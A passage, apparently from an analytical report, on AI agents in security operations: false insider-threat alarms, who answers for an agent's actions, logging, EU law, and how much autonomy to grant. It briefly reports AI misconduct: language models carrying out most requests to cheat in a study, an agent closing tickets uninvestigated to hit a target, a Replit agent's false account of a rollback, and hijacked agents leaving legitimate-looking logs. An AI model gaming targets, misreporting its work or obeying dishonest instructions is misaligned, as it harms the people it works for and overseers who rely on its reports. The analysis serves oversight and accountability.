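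The sellers who commission such surveys benefit when buyers are alarmed, and they aren't always independent of one another. In April, Dashlane (2026) announced a product integration with KnowBe4, in which Dashlane's software detects risky behaviour and KnowBe4's supplies the training. Their surveys agree and may both be right, but they shouldn't count as two disinterested sources.

Speakers can also draw exaggerated conclusions from reliable figures. Juncker cited research that 22% of files uploaded to AI tools contain confidential information. He then calculated that 100 employees sending 20 prompts a day would expose about 400 files daily, but this is roughly right only if every prompt has a file attached.

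Records of actual connections don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. Nudge Security, which monitors its customers' cloud services, detected a median of seven agents in organisations that had any, and more than ten in about 44% of those organisations. Help Net Security reports that agents often ran with the access of the employee who had set them up. The figures cover only companies that bought the product, and many of the agents may have been approved.

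### Was it the employee or her agent?

Behaviour-monitoring software learns what is normal for each account, such as its usual hours and the amount of data it handles, and raises a risk score when activity changes. This works best when only one person uses the account. If an accounting employee's AI assistant searches her files at night, the software may flag her for possible data theft. If the assistant does this every night for a month, night-time searches become normal for her account, and a thief who does the same may not trigger an alert.

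Investigators have some clues to whether an employee or an agent downloaded the files. If the agent used a token, they may be able to trace it to the name of the connected application, but if it used a shared password, the login looks ordinary. If the employee's laptop was off during the downloads, she probably didn't make them by hand, although a thief with her password could have. The number of requests exposed the OneDrive agent, but a backup program can also make thousands, and an agent that opens one file a minute may look human.

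Rex Booth, head of security at the identity company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account. An AI agent using a person's login is a fourth possible explanation for the activity. Only 33% of organisations in Proofpoint's *2026 AI and Human Risk Landscape Report* (2026) were fully prepared to investigate incidents involving AI.

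### A false alarm

Suppose the accounting employee's assistant can also open the company's shared drive. She asks it one evening to match last year's invoices to their contracts, then goes to bed. (The case is invented.)

1. At 01:15 the assistant starts downloading 3,200 files through her login. She normally opens about 40 a day.
2. The monitoring software raises her risk score, and raises it further because she resigned last week.
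3. The SOC's triage agent reports probable theft by a departing employee and recommends locking her account. The analyst on duty approves.
4. At 08:30 she can't sign in, and the help desk can tell her only that security has locked the account.
5. At 09:15 her manager asks why she downloaded the contracts archive in the middle of the night.

She replies that she was asleep and downloaded nothing. She believes this, but the log has her name on it, so she appears to be lying. She may not think of the assistant, because she asked it to match invoices, not to download an archive.

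The employee wasn't trying to steal the files, but the alarm correctly flagged a problem with them. Thousands of company documents may now be on the servers of a provider with which her employer has no contract. Her best defence against an accusation of theft is to admit that she connected an agent without permission.

The analyst had good reason to stop the downloads at 01:40. If the records identified the connected application, cancelling its access would have stopped the downloads and left the employee's account working. If a thief might have had her password, locking the account was the safer choice. In either case, nobody needed to tell her manager before phoning her. A useful first question would have been "Have you connected any apps or assistants to your account?" because it doesn't assume that she started the downloads herself.

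Inside Privacy reports that CISA's January 2026 guidance calls for insider threat teams that draw on several disciplines. Such a team could set a rule that a manager doesn't learn an employee's name until someone has checked who or what used the account.

Agents can make these false alarms more common. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, one of whom is stealing data. In a given month, its software has a 90% chance of flagging the thief and a 1% chance of flagging each innocent employee. It will flag about 20 innocent people, so roughly one flag in 23 is correct. If 200 of the innocent employees run agents under their own logins, and the agents' activity raises each of those employees' chance of being flagged to 10%, the software will flag about 38 innocent people, and only one flag in 43 will be correct. A manager who treats each flag as a probable theft will almost always question an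 innocent person.

### When agents watch employees

Agents also monitor staff directly. The South Florida agent looked up the owner of each machine involved in an alert. An analyst then knows whom to phone, but the owner's name also goes into a security record, even if the alert is false.

Other products rank people. In March, Dashlane (2026) introduced an AI assistant that can tell administrators, for example, which employees have the most compromised credentials on critical applications. It also predicts who is likely to fix the problem unprompted and who needs intervention. A prediction that an employee won't act is a judgement about her, which is harder to check and correct than a report of a compromised password, and she may never learn that the software made it.

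Daily Maverick's *The AI-human collision* (2026) describes Jem, a South African HR software company that uses an AI assistant to scan its own staff's Slack and other internal messages. The assistant flagged that the chief technology officer had worked three weekends in a row without management's knowledge, which prompted a check on his mental health. Jem's chief executive, Simon Ellis, acknowledges that employees and employers have to be comfortable with "a ton of surveillance". The purpose was supportive, but the same monitoring could also be used to identify staff who never work weekends.

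The security case for monitoring is that insiders already have legitimate access, so controls designed to keep outsiders out won't stop them. Martin and Mercer argue that AI could find early signs of trouble in access logs too large for an investigator to read. Aviv Nahum, who runs the insider-risk company Above Security, complained to SecureWorld that most organisations reconstruct what happened only after HR or the legal department raises a concern. Monitoring can also protect employees. In the 02:10 case, it could reveal the theft of the accounting employee's password before the thief used her name to defraud a supplier.

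Most insider incidents are not malicious. TechTarget cites a Ponemon report that attributes 53% of incidents to negligence or error, 20% to compromised or manipulated users and 27% to malice. An employer that treats every detection as a disciplinary matter will therefore be wrong about most of them.

The privacy objection to monitoring is strongest for messages. An agent looking for stolen data may read about an employee's illness, her complaint about a manager or a colleague's divorce. Employers in many places have long been able to read work messages, within legal limits, but reading everyone's messages would have taken too many people. An agent removes that limit. Records of account logins and connected applications reveal far less about someone's private life, and they are better evidence of an unapproved agent.

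The second objection is that the monitoring can make mistakes, even when it works as advertised. Security MEA's *AI Becomes a Rising Insider Threat, Gurucul Reports 90% Firm Impact* repeats a claim that the vendor Gurucul's agent for triaging insider cases yields an 83% return on investment. That figure doesn't measure how often the agent suspects the wrong employee, who bears part of the harm when it does.

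### Reporting and concealment

Monitoring can also damage trust, and a security team depends on employees to report what it can't see. The accounting employee knows about her forgotten token long before any software finds it. If she expects a reprimand, she may quietly cancel it or leave it active, and the company won't learn what the assistant read.

The KnowBe4 survey has the closest evidence on reporting. In it, 89% of employees agreed that they felt safe reporting security mistakes, but the share who strongly agreed was 54% in the Americas, 42% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 29% in the Asia-Pacific region. Asia-Pacific employees were also less likely to agree strongly that their manager or IT team was supportive, so part of the difference may come from how people in different countries answer surveys. However, 42% of security leaders said their organisation typically responds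 to an inadvertent mistake with both support and a formal warning, and another 9% said it disciplines or dismisses the person.

Concealment is common. In Zapier's survey, 24% of workers had tried other ways around AI restrictions, such as copying data into a personal tool or using a different browser. Of those who used their own AI accounts, 53% preferred the interface of their own tools and 39% found it too slow or difficult to get an account from their employer, so fear of being watched doesn't seem to be the main reason. Faster approval of good tools might therefore reduce concealment more than closer monitoring would.

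KnowBe4 and Zapier did not compare monitored employees with unmonitored ones, so their results can't show whether monitoring makes people hide more or report less. Mika Aalto, who runs the security-training company Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that "fear-based monitoring" has failed to change behaviour, but he sells an alternative. An employer could run a small test by letting one department declare its unapproved agents without penalty, then comparing those declarations with the connections that the employer's software finds in other departments.

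Even without that test, an employer has good reason to check which applications are connected to company accounts before it monitors employees' conversations. It can list the applications with access, ask each employee which ones she still needs, and revoke access for the rest. This would have found the accounting employee's assistant in spring without anyone reading her messages or questioning her honesty.

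## Responsibility: who answers for what an agent did

Suppose the analyst in the 02:10 case approves the agent's request to lock the accounting employee's account. The employee was only travelling, and the lock stops a payment run that 40 suppliers were waiting for. When the company asks who is responsible, it could mean any of four things.

| Notion | Question | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Whose actions led to the harm? | The agent, the analyst, the engineers who set the agent up, and whoever made the payment run depend on one person's account |
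| Moral blame | Who did wrong and could have known better? | It depends on what each of these people knew and could do |
| Answerability | Who has to explain what happened? | Probably the agent's named owner or the head of the SOC |
| Legal liability | Who has to pay compensation or a penalty? | Usually the company |

Different parties may have to explain what an agent did, pay for it or take the blame. The head of the SOC may have to explain a lock that she only learned about the next morning, and the company may owe late fees even if nobody did anything wrong. The agent is one of the causes, but on most philosophical accounts it can't be to blame. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) points out that these accounts reserve moral agency for humans with the capacities of an adult.

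Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, argue that however people work with an agent, "human accountability for the outcome remains constant." This is right in the sense that a person has to explain the outcome. But it doesn't specify which person, or distinguish explaining the outcome from being to blame for it. A company could use the same sentence to put all the blame on the analyst because her name is on the approval.

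### "The employee approved it, so the employee is responsible"

As a claim about blame, this argument needs several premises.

1. The analyst approved the lock.
2. She had control, because the lock would not have happened without her approval.
3. She knew what the lock would do, or could easily have found out.
4. She was free to refuse.
5. Anyone who meets these conditions is to blame for the result.

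The second premise is true of her, but it is also true of the engineers, because the lock wouldn't have happened if they had made the agent check for payment runs. Whether the third and fourth premises are true depends on the circumstances, as three versions of the case show.

In the first version, the analyst clicks "approve" on a quiet night without reading the request. She would have learned from its first line that the lock would stop the morning's payments. All the argument's premises hold, so she is to blame. She could reply that most people would have done the same, as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands suggests, but that doesn't make her lapse reasonable. Her manager is also to blame if the manager knew how often people approve requests unread and still relied on approval alone, since the argument doesn't limit blame to one person.

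In the second version, the agent's summary wrongly says that no payments depend on the account. The analyst reads it carefully and believes it. Her ignorance excuses her unless she should have known better. If her training told her to check the server's own list of scheduled jobs, which was one click away, she bears some blame. If the screen showed her only the summary, the people who designed it bear most of the blame. Either way, she should have to explain what she saw and why she accepted it.

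In the third version, her manager expects her to clear 2,400 requests in an eight-hour shift, or 12 seconds each. She can refuse any single request, but refusing every request she had no time to examine would make her miss her target and leave real thieves with access. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which give a person an option without a real chance to prevent the harm. The manager who set the quota effectively decided that nobody would review the requests. The analyst is still to blame if she noticed that a request was wrong and approved it anyway. She may also be at fault for not reporting that the quota was impossible, if she could have done so without risking her job.

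People's own sense of responsibility is a poor guide in such cases. Faas and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. An AI system let some participants choose from all six possible actions and limited others to four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one action available felt less responsible than the rest, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants could also reject every option, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

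The volunteers had nothing at stake, and the experiment measured only how they felt. Still, it suggests that an analyst who says "it was my fault" may sincerely believe it and be wrong. The group with one option didn't hold the drone's developer more responsible than the other groups did, so the responsibility they no longer felt did not simply pass to the developer. The questionnaire didn't ask about the organisation operating the drone, which corresponds to the employer who sets the quota.

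### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that in accidents with automated systems, the human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control over what the system did, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running. Even so, early headlines blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote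 that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, and one pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and was replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

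A SOC that requires analysts to approve an agent's actions risks putting too much blame on the analyst who approved a harmful one. Investigators can find her name in the approval log within minutes, but the decisions that made her error likely may be spread over months and several companies. An employee whose AI assistant downloads files under her login is in a similar position, because hers is the only name in the record.

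Elish chose famous accidents and wrote about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, so her article can't show how often operators take undeserved blame or whether courts make the same mistake. She also gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The screen indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose, so technicians gave it again. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then, inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A company that wants to avoid the crumple zone could therefore leave individuals' names out of its first incident report.

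### If nobody is to blame, why read the request?

If an analyst expects her employer to blame every bad approval on poor design, she has less reason to read the next request. Elish's own example of a self-driving Uber test car, which killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, partly supports this worry. The car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the vehicle's built-in emergency braking. But police said that the safety driver had been streaming a television show. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while Uber faced no criminal charge. People are bad at the job she was given, but she also seems to have been careless.

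*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) proposes that responsibility should rest on people who have both discretion and something to lose. People in a moral crumple zone have something to lose but no discretion. The careless analyst meets both conditions. The analyst with 12 seconds per request has almost no discretion, but her manager has plenty. Punishing her wouldn't give her more time to read, while holding the manager responsible might lead to a lower quota. The worry about carelessness therefore applies at least as much to managers, who have little reason to design a better process if they can always blame the person who clicked.

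*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) goes further and would place responsibility entirely on the people who configure an agent. It also favours strict liability for companies, under which they pay for the harm without anyone having to prove fault. A company could then not defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, and it would have a reason to improve its approvals. But strict liability determines only who pays. If the configurers also took all the moral blame, the analyst who didn't read a clear warning would bear none, which is hard to accept.

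### Giving an agent a target and asking no questions

Employees can also avoid knowledge on purpose. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether delegating to a machine makes cheating easier. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time paid best. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. Two runs of the experiment, the first with 597 people and the second with 801, produced very similar results.

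| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| By choosing example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| By setting a goal between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

More participants asked for cheating the less exactly they had to spell it out. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to the discomfort of knowingly being dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to state the lie, so her dishonesty is easier to ignore than if she had to write "if the die shows 1, report 6".

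Probably fewer than 85% of participants meant to cheat. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so participants who set it at random would have counted as honest only 14% of the time. The main findings held when the researchers measured the reported rolls instead, so the instruction format did matter.

In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as most employees do with an agent. About a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Participants didn't ask machines to cheat noticeably more than they asked other people to. In the die game and a second game about declaring income for tax, people carried out about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. Language models obeyed more often, carrying out about 60% of such requests in the tax game and 95% in the die game.

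The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. These are now old, and current models may refuse more often. General reminders about fairness had little effect on three of the four in the die game. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. This is awkward for employers because someone has to write a separate ban for each task.

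Delegation to people can have similar effects. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment in which people who had to pick someone to divide money for them tended to choose those who gave the least away. The paper itself found that delegating to machines encouraged cooperation in a game about a shared danger, so delegating to machines doesn't always make people behave worse.

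The goal dial is the most instructive part of the experiments for an office. A SOC manager might tell the triage agent to get the number of open tickets below 50 by Friday and not ask how. If the agent closes 300 tickets without investigating them, she can truthfully say that she never told it to and didn't know. The analyst with the misleading summary didn't know either, but had tried to find out, whereas the manager gave an instruction that let her avoid finding out. Her ignorance is therefore a weak excuse, and it is weaker still if she earns a bonus for meeting the target.

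The experiments involved stakes of a few cents and no employer, so they can't show how many managers would do this. But they support the rule that whoever gives an agent a target must also write down what it may not do to reach it. Köbis and colleagues add that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, which would deter some cheating if the evidence were good enough.

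### What the records can't show

It is often hard to establish who is responsible for what an agent did. Borrowed logins make it unclear who acted, and when several agents share a task, even accurate logs may not explain a mistake. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a group of agents that makes an error when approving a payment or updating a record. One agent plans, another retrieves information and a third acts, so nobody can easily tell which agent or design choice caused the error.

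For example, a planning agent may assign two sub-agents to pay an invoice. The first reads the supplier's bank details from an email, and the second sends the money to a thief. The second agent's log shows a valid instruction, and the planner's log shows an ordinary invoice. If the first agent's log keeps the account number but not the email, investigators can't tell whether the email was forged or the agent misread a genuine one. A forgery would point to an attacker and to whoever let the agent trust emailed bank details, while a misreading would point to the agent's designers.

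Rerunning the agents won't necessarily help, because the same prompt can produce different actions. The agencies also note that some tools work outside the monitored area, and that agents' logs are so long and repetitive that the useful entries are hard to find.

Investigators also cannot rely on an agent's own account of what it did. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* calls such accounts a "post-hoc mirage" and argues that the only source of truth should be records that the surrounding infrastructure captures at the time. These records are much better evidence of which commands ran, as the Replit agent's false statement about the rollback suggests. But they are not enough on their own, because a hijacked agent's entries can look legitimate. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check one another.

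A record that could settle who was responsible for an agent's action would need to contain:

- the person who made the request, and her exact words;
- the identity of the agent that acted, along with its model version and standing instructions at the time;
- the chain of authority, meaning who let each agent or sub-agent act, for what purpose and until when;
- what the agent read, with a copy of anything that could change later;
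- every action and its result, as recorded by the system that carried it out;
- what the reviewer saw on the screen, which choices she had and what she chose;
- how long she took, and how many other requests were waiting.

The first five items largely follow the agencies' advice to give each agent its own identity, keep unified logs and record who delegated what. The last two are additions. Without them, an investigator would see the same entry, "approved by analyst", whether the analyst didn't read the request, was misled by the summary or had only 12 seconds to decide. But timing each decision also monitors staff. An employer could limit the intrusion by opening these details only after an incident.

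Logs have to be protected from the people and agents they describe. The agencies advise running agents where they can't write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. They also tell organisations to decide in advance who is accountable for errors. Such a policy can establish who must explain an incident, but not who was morally to blame, and it doesn't bind a supplier or customer who suffers a loss.

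### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act deals directly with human oversight, but its main duties for employers, which concern "high-risk" systems, have not yet taken effect. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer with 12 seconds per request would hardly meet that standard. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations* states that deployers must also keep automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short for an intrusion discovered a year later.

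Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, as the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, says the explanation must cover the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

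These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to the institute's *Article 26* page, deployers' duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. No court can therefore have ruled yet on whether an employer broke them.

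It is also uncertain which security agents will count as high-risk. Annex III includes systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour. This probably covers an agent that scores employees as possible data thieves, but probably not one that only checks web-server logs for intrusions. The triage agent in the 02:10 case is harder to classify because it reads an employee's records to judge a login.

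The postponement to 2027 doesn't suspend employers' duty to tell staff about such systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 92* quotes the Act's statement that existing duties to inform and consult workers continue, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act still lets countries protect workers more strongly. In Germany, for example, works councils already have a say over technology that can monitor employees.

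Data-protection law applies now. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for instance where the person has explicitly consented, but she can then still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. A lock that lasts one night is probably not significant enough, while an automatic dismissal would be. (The UK relaxed its own version of the rule in 2025.)

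An employer is unlikely to avoid Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. European data-protection authorities say in their guidance that token human involvement doesn't count. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's theft score might itself be the decision if a manager relies heavily on it to dismiss someone. But the judgment concerned loans, and it leaves open how closely a manager must examine a case before the decision counts as the manager's own.

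### Who pays, and who faces discipline

In many countries, an employer has to compensate people whom an employee wrongfully harms in the course of her work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This vicarious liability has limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who had published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal grudge. An analyst who approves a request too quickly is still doing her job, so her employer would normally be liable if her carelessness was a legal wrong.

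Vicarious liability fits less well when the agent erred and no employee was careless, because an agent is neither an employee nor a legal person. Someone who suffers a loss may have to show that the company itself broke a contract or was negligent in setting up or supervising the agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. The decision concerned a small claim about a chatbot's advice and doesn't bind other courts. It also doesn't settle whether a company must pay for every unforeseeable act of an agent, as it often must for an employee's.

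Whether an employer can recover its loss from the software's vendor depends largely on their contract. A revised EU directive, which member states had to adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, makes producers of defective software strictly liable. But it protects individuals and doesn't cover the loss of data used for work, so it would be of little use to a company whose agent deleted its customer records.

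Employers can recover the loss from an employee more easily in some countries than in others. German labour courts usually require the employee to pay nothing for slight negligence, a share of the loss for ordinary negligence and often the full amount for gross negligence. Under these rules, the analyst with the impossible quota would probably owe nothing, while the one who ignored a clear warning might owe something.

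Discipline is the consequence an analyst is most likely to face, because it doesn't require a lawsuit. Most American employers can dismiss someone without proving that she was at fault. When a British employee is protected against unfair dismissal, an employer that dismisses her for misconduct must honestly believe she is guilty, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. An approval log is weak evidence for that belief. A fair investigator would show the analyst the request exactly as it appeared when she approved it and ask how she understood it. The investigator would also check how many requests she had to handle and how often her colleagues approve similar ones.

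An employee who connected an unapproved agent is in a weaker position in one respect, because nobody rushed her into it. But many UK workers in Dashlane's survey had never received guidance on what is safe to share with AI. Before disciplining her for breaking a rule, an employer should be able to show that it told her the rule and that she could reasonably have understood that clicking "allow" would break it.

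## How much an agent should be allowed to do alone

An employer that is responsible for an agent's actions must decide which of them the agent may take without asking. Graduated autonomy means giving an agent more freedom in steps, based on its record and the stakes of each action. For example, a SOC might let its triage agent search login records on its own from the first day, let it lock ordinary accounts after a successful trial, and never let it delete logs.

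Five properties should set the level for each action.

- Reversibility: whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly.
- Reach: how many people it affects.
- Sensitivity: what data it exposes or changes.
- Speed of the threat: how much damage an attacker could do while the agent waits for an answer.
- Track record: how well the agent has performed this particular action in tests and in use.

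The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies likewise recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. An agent that misreads a login could also misjudge whether the case is serious enough to ask a person about.

A good track record takes longer to establish than it may seem. If an agent locks 100 accounts without a mistake, its true error rate could still be 3%, because an agent with that error rate would make no mistakes in 100 locks about one time in 20. A good record of quarantining emails is also weak evidence that an agent can be trusted to lock accounts, and a new model needs new tests. The agencies advise organisations to use continuous evaluation to decide when to widen an agent's freedom and when to withdraw it. They also want software to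 restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. Automatic restriction is useful because a manager who relies on the time an agent saves may be slow to restrict it.

### Low-risk tasks and sensitive data

Taken literally, the six agencies' advice to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" would keep agents out of most of a SOC's work. Judging the 02:10 login requires sensitive information about the accounting employee, including her location, her recent logins and probably her mailbox rules. An agent could still summarise public threat reports, but it couldn't investigate many alerts.

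The agencies' other advice suggests a less strict reading. For high-stakes actions, they recommend requiring agreement from several agents and approval from a person, which would be unnecessary if agents only did low-risk tasks. They also present their caution as lasting only until security practices, tests and standards mature.

One of the six, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), itself plans to give defensive agents considerable power. In July 2026 it set out plans for Cyber Shield, a national system of such agents. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reports that the owners of each system would authorise AI to make "significant real-time changes" to defend it. The NCSC acknowledges that the project faces serious delivery challenges, so the plan isn't evidence that such agents are safe today.

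Part of the disagreement comes from treating access to sensitive data and write access as one question. An agent that reads login histories but can't change anything or send data out could still invade an employee's privacy. An agent that can lock accounts could stop a payment run without reading any messages. A SOC should therefore decide separately what an agent may read and what it may change. Since the SOC can't avoid sensitive data, it should limit each search to what the alert requires and block the routes by which the data could leave.

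### The case for wider autonomy

The usual argument for letting agents act alone is that attacks have become too fast for people. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* quotes the NCSC as saying that "activities that once took weeks can now take minutes". The NCSC was referring to tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and scouting a target, not whole attacks.

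The three South Florida analysts who used the agent most took a median of 7.6 to 20.6 minutes to close a ticket in 2026. If a thief can copy a mailbox in five minutes, the analysts would be too late to stop it even if they opened the ticket at once.

The number of alerts is a better argument for letting an agent act alone, because it doesn't depend on how attackers use AI. At ten minutes each, 1,000 alerts a day would take 167 hours, which is a full shift for 21 analysts. A SOC with five analysts on duty would get through 240, and the other 760 would get no decision unless an agent made it. In its Annual Review, summarised in techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, the NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-enabled defence. But organisations that can't hire enough analysts have the most to gain from an agent that acts alone, provided it is reliable.

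Some threats also leave no time for a person to decide. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) give the example of a compromised power substation that a smart grid may need to isolate within milliseconds to prevent cascading failures. The example supports automating the response, but it is a poor argument for using an AI agent, since a language model typically needs seconds to choose a single action. Engineers would have to authorise the response in advance and leave it to fixed rules, which an agent could help them write and test.

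### The case for restraint

Rik Ferguson of the security vendor Forescout, who supports Cyber Shield, warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that a wrong defensive action in critical environments "can be as disruptive as the attack itself". For example, a hospital that disconnects its patient records to stop an intruder loses access to them, just as it would if the intruder had taken them offline.

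This is also why defenders can't simply copy attackers who use agents. If an agent crashes a server, an attacker may lose an opportunity, but a defender has caused an outage. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September, Dave Chismon cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. Chismon accepts that agentic defence might struggle to keep up with AI-enabled attacks as a result. He wants defenders to estimate how risky each defensive action is and automate the least risky first, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*.

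It can be hard to prove that an action is low-risk. Suppose an agent is about to block a network route that no customer seems to use. The company can be sure the block is harmless only if it knows every route its customers use, including one that a single customer uses for its annual accounts. Chismon asks for research into whether AI could establish this conclusively from traffic logs.

Speed may also matter less than its advocates suggest, because many attacks are preventable. The NCSC supported organisations through 337 incidents in the year to August 2026 and concluded that most successful attacks still exploit familiar weaknesses. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or the exploitation of public-facing applications or remote services.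 Employers can prevent many of these by installing updates and improving how staff sign in, neither of which requires an agent with write access. But prevention sometimes fails, and a quick lock would help when a thief has a valid account.

Shahriar and colleagues found that offensive agents are more autonomous than defensive ones, which often need human approval. The same language model can power either kind, so the difference comes from how much authority designers give the agent. The finding mainly describes research systems, and it doesn't show that the approvals prevent harm. People approve many dangerous requests, so requiring approval can slow the defence down without making it much safer.

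### When to act without waiting

A simple rule can show when the danger of waiting outweighs the danger of a mistake. Let p be the probability that an attack is real, F the cost of acting wrongly, and D the extra loss from waiting for a person if the attack is real. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because the action is wrong only if there is no attack. Waiting has an expected cost of pD. Acting is therefore better when pD is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

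p > F / (F + D)

| Action | F | D | Act at once if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock one employee's account | $2,000 | $50,000 | About 4% |
| Shut down a production server | $200,000 | $50,000 | 80% |

These amounts are invented, but they show why a SOC shouldn't require the same level of confidence for every action. An agent that is 50% sure of an attack should lock the account but leave the server running until someone has checked it.

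D has to be the loss that acting would prevent, minus the cost of any disruption the action causes even when the attack is real. Shutting down the server stops the company's sales whether or not there is an intruder. If the intruder would do only $50,000 of damage, a shutdown that costs $200,000 would never be worth it.

D also depends on how long the agent would have to wait. Suppose the $50,000 builds up evenly over an hour. If an analyst can answer in five minutes, D falls to about $4,200 and the threshold for locking the account rises from 4% to 32%. A SOC can therefore justify giving the agent more autonomy at night, when nobody is at the desk. This assumes the analyst decides correctly. If she would approve almost anything, waiting for her achieves little.

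At the 4% threshold, the SOC breaks even with 25 wrongful locks for every attack it stops. Those lockouts may be worthwhile for the company, but F should also include the harm to the employee, such as a missed deadline or an awkward conversation with her manager. Otherwise the employer will lock too many people out.

### Bad estimates and deliberate provocation

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. Suppose an agent estimates that each of 1,000 unusual logins has a 10% chance of being an attack, but only 1% of them are attacks. The agent locks all 1,000 accounts, and the 990 wrongful locks cost $1.98 million. Waiting for a person each time would have cost $500,000.

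Real attacks are so rare that even reaching the 4% threshold takes strong evidence. In the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, about one alert in 10,000 came from a real attack. Starting from that rate, the evidence has to be about 400 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless case to reach 4%, and about 40,000 times as likely to reach 80%. A login from an unfamiliar country is not nearly that strong on its own, because staff travel.

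A language model's statement that it is "90% confident" isn't a reliable estimate of p. A SOC should instead estimate p from how often similar alerts turned out to be real. This takes time, because 100 alerts at the 4% threshold contain only about four attacks.

An attacker can also provoke the action. Suppose he has the usernames of 500 employees but none of their passwords. He tries passwords from abroad until the agent locks all 500 accounts, which costs the company $1 million at $2,000 each. The agent estimated p correctly, because someone was attacking, but it overestimated D, because an attacker without a working password could have done little damage while the agent waited.

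The true cost would probably be higher than $1 million, because locking out 500 people at once is worse than locking them out one at a time. If the locked accounts include those of the SOC's own analysts, nobody may be able to undo the damage. The rule doesn't reflect this because it is applied to each account separately.

A cap on automatic account locks would help. For example, after five locks in an hour, the agent would have to call a person. An attacker who knows about the cap could use it up with decoys before logging in to the stolen account, so the sixth case should go to the front of an analyst's queue. The SOC also needs a few emergency accounts that the agent can't lock.

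### Five actions compared

The table uses the five properties to assign common SOC actions to Mohsin and colleagues' levels. At Level 2 the agent waits for approval, and at Level 3 it acts while a person supervises. The chosen levels are a judgement, and a SOC should adjust them to its own systems and test results.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Main danger | Suggested level |
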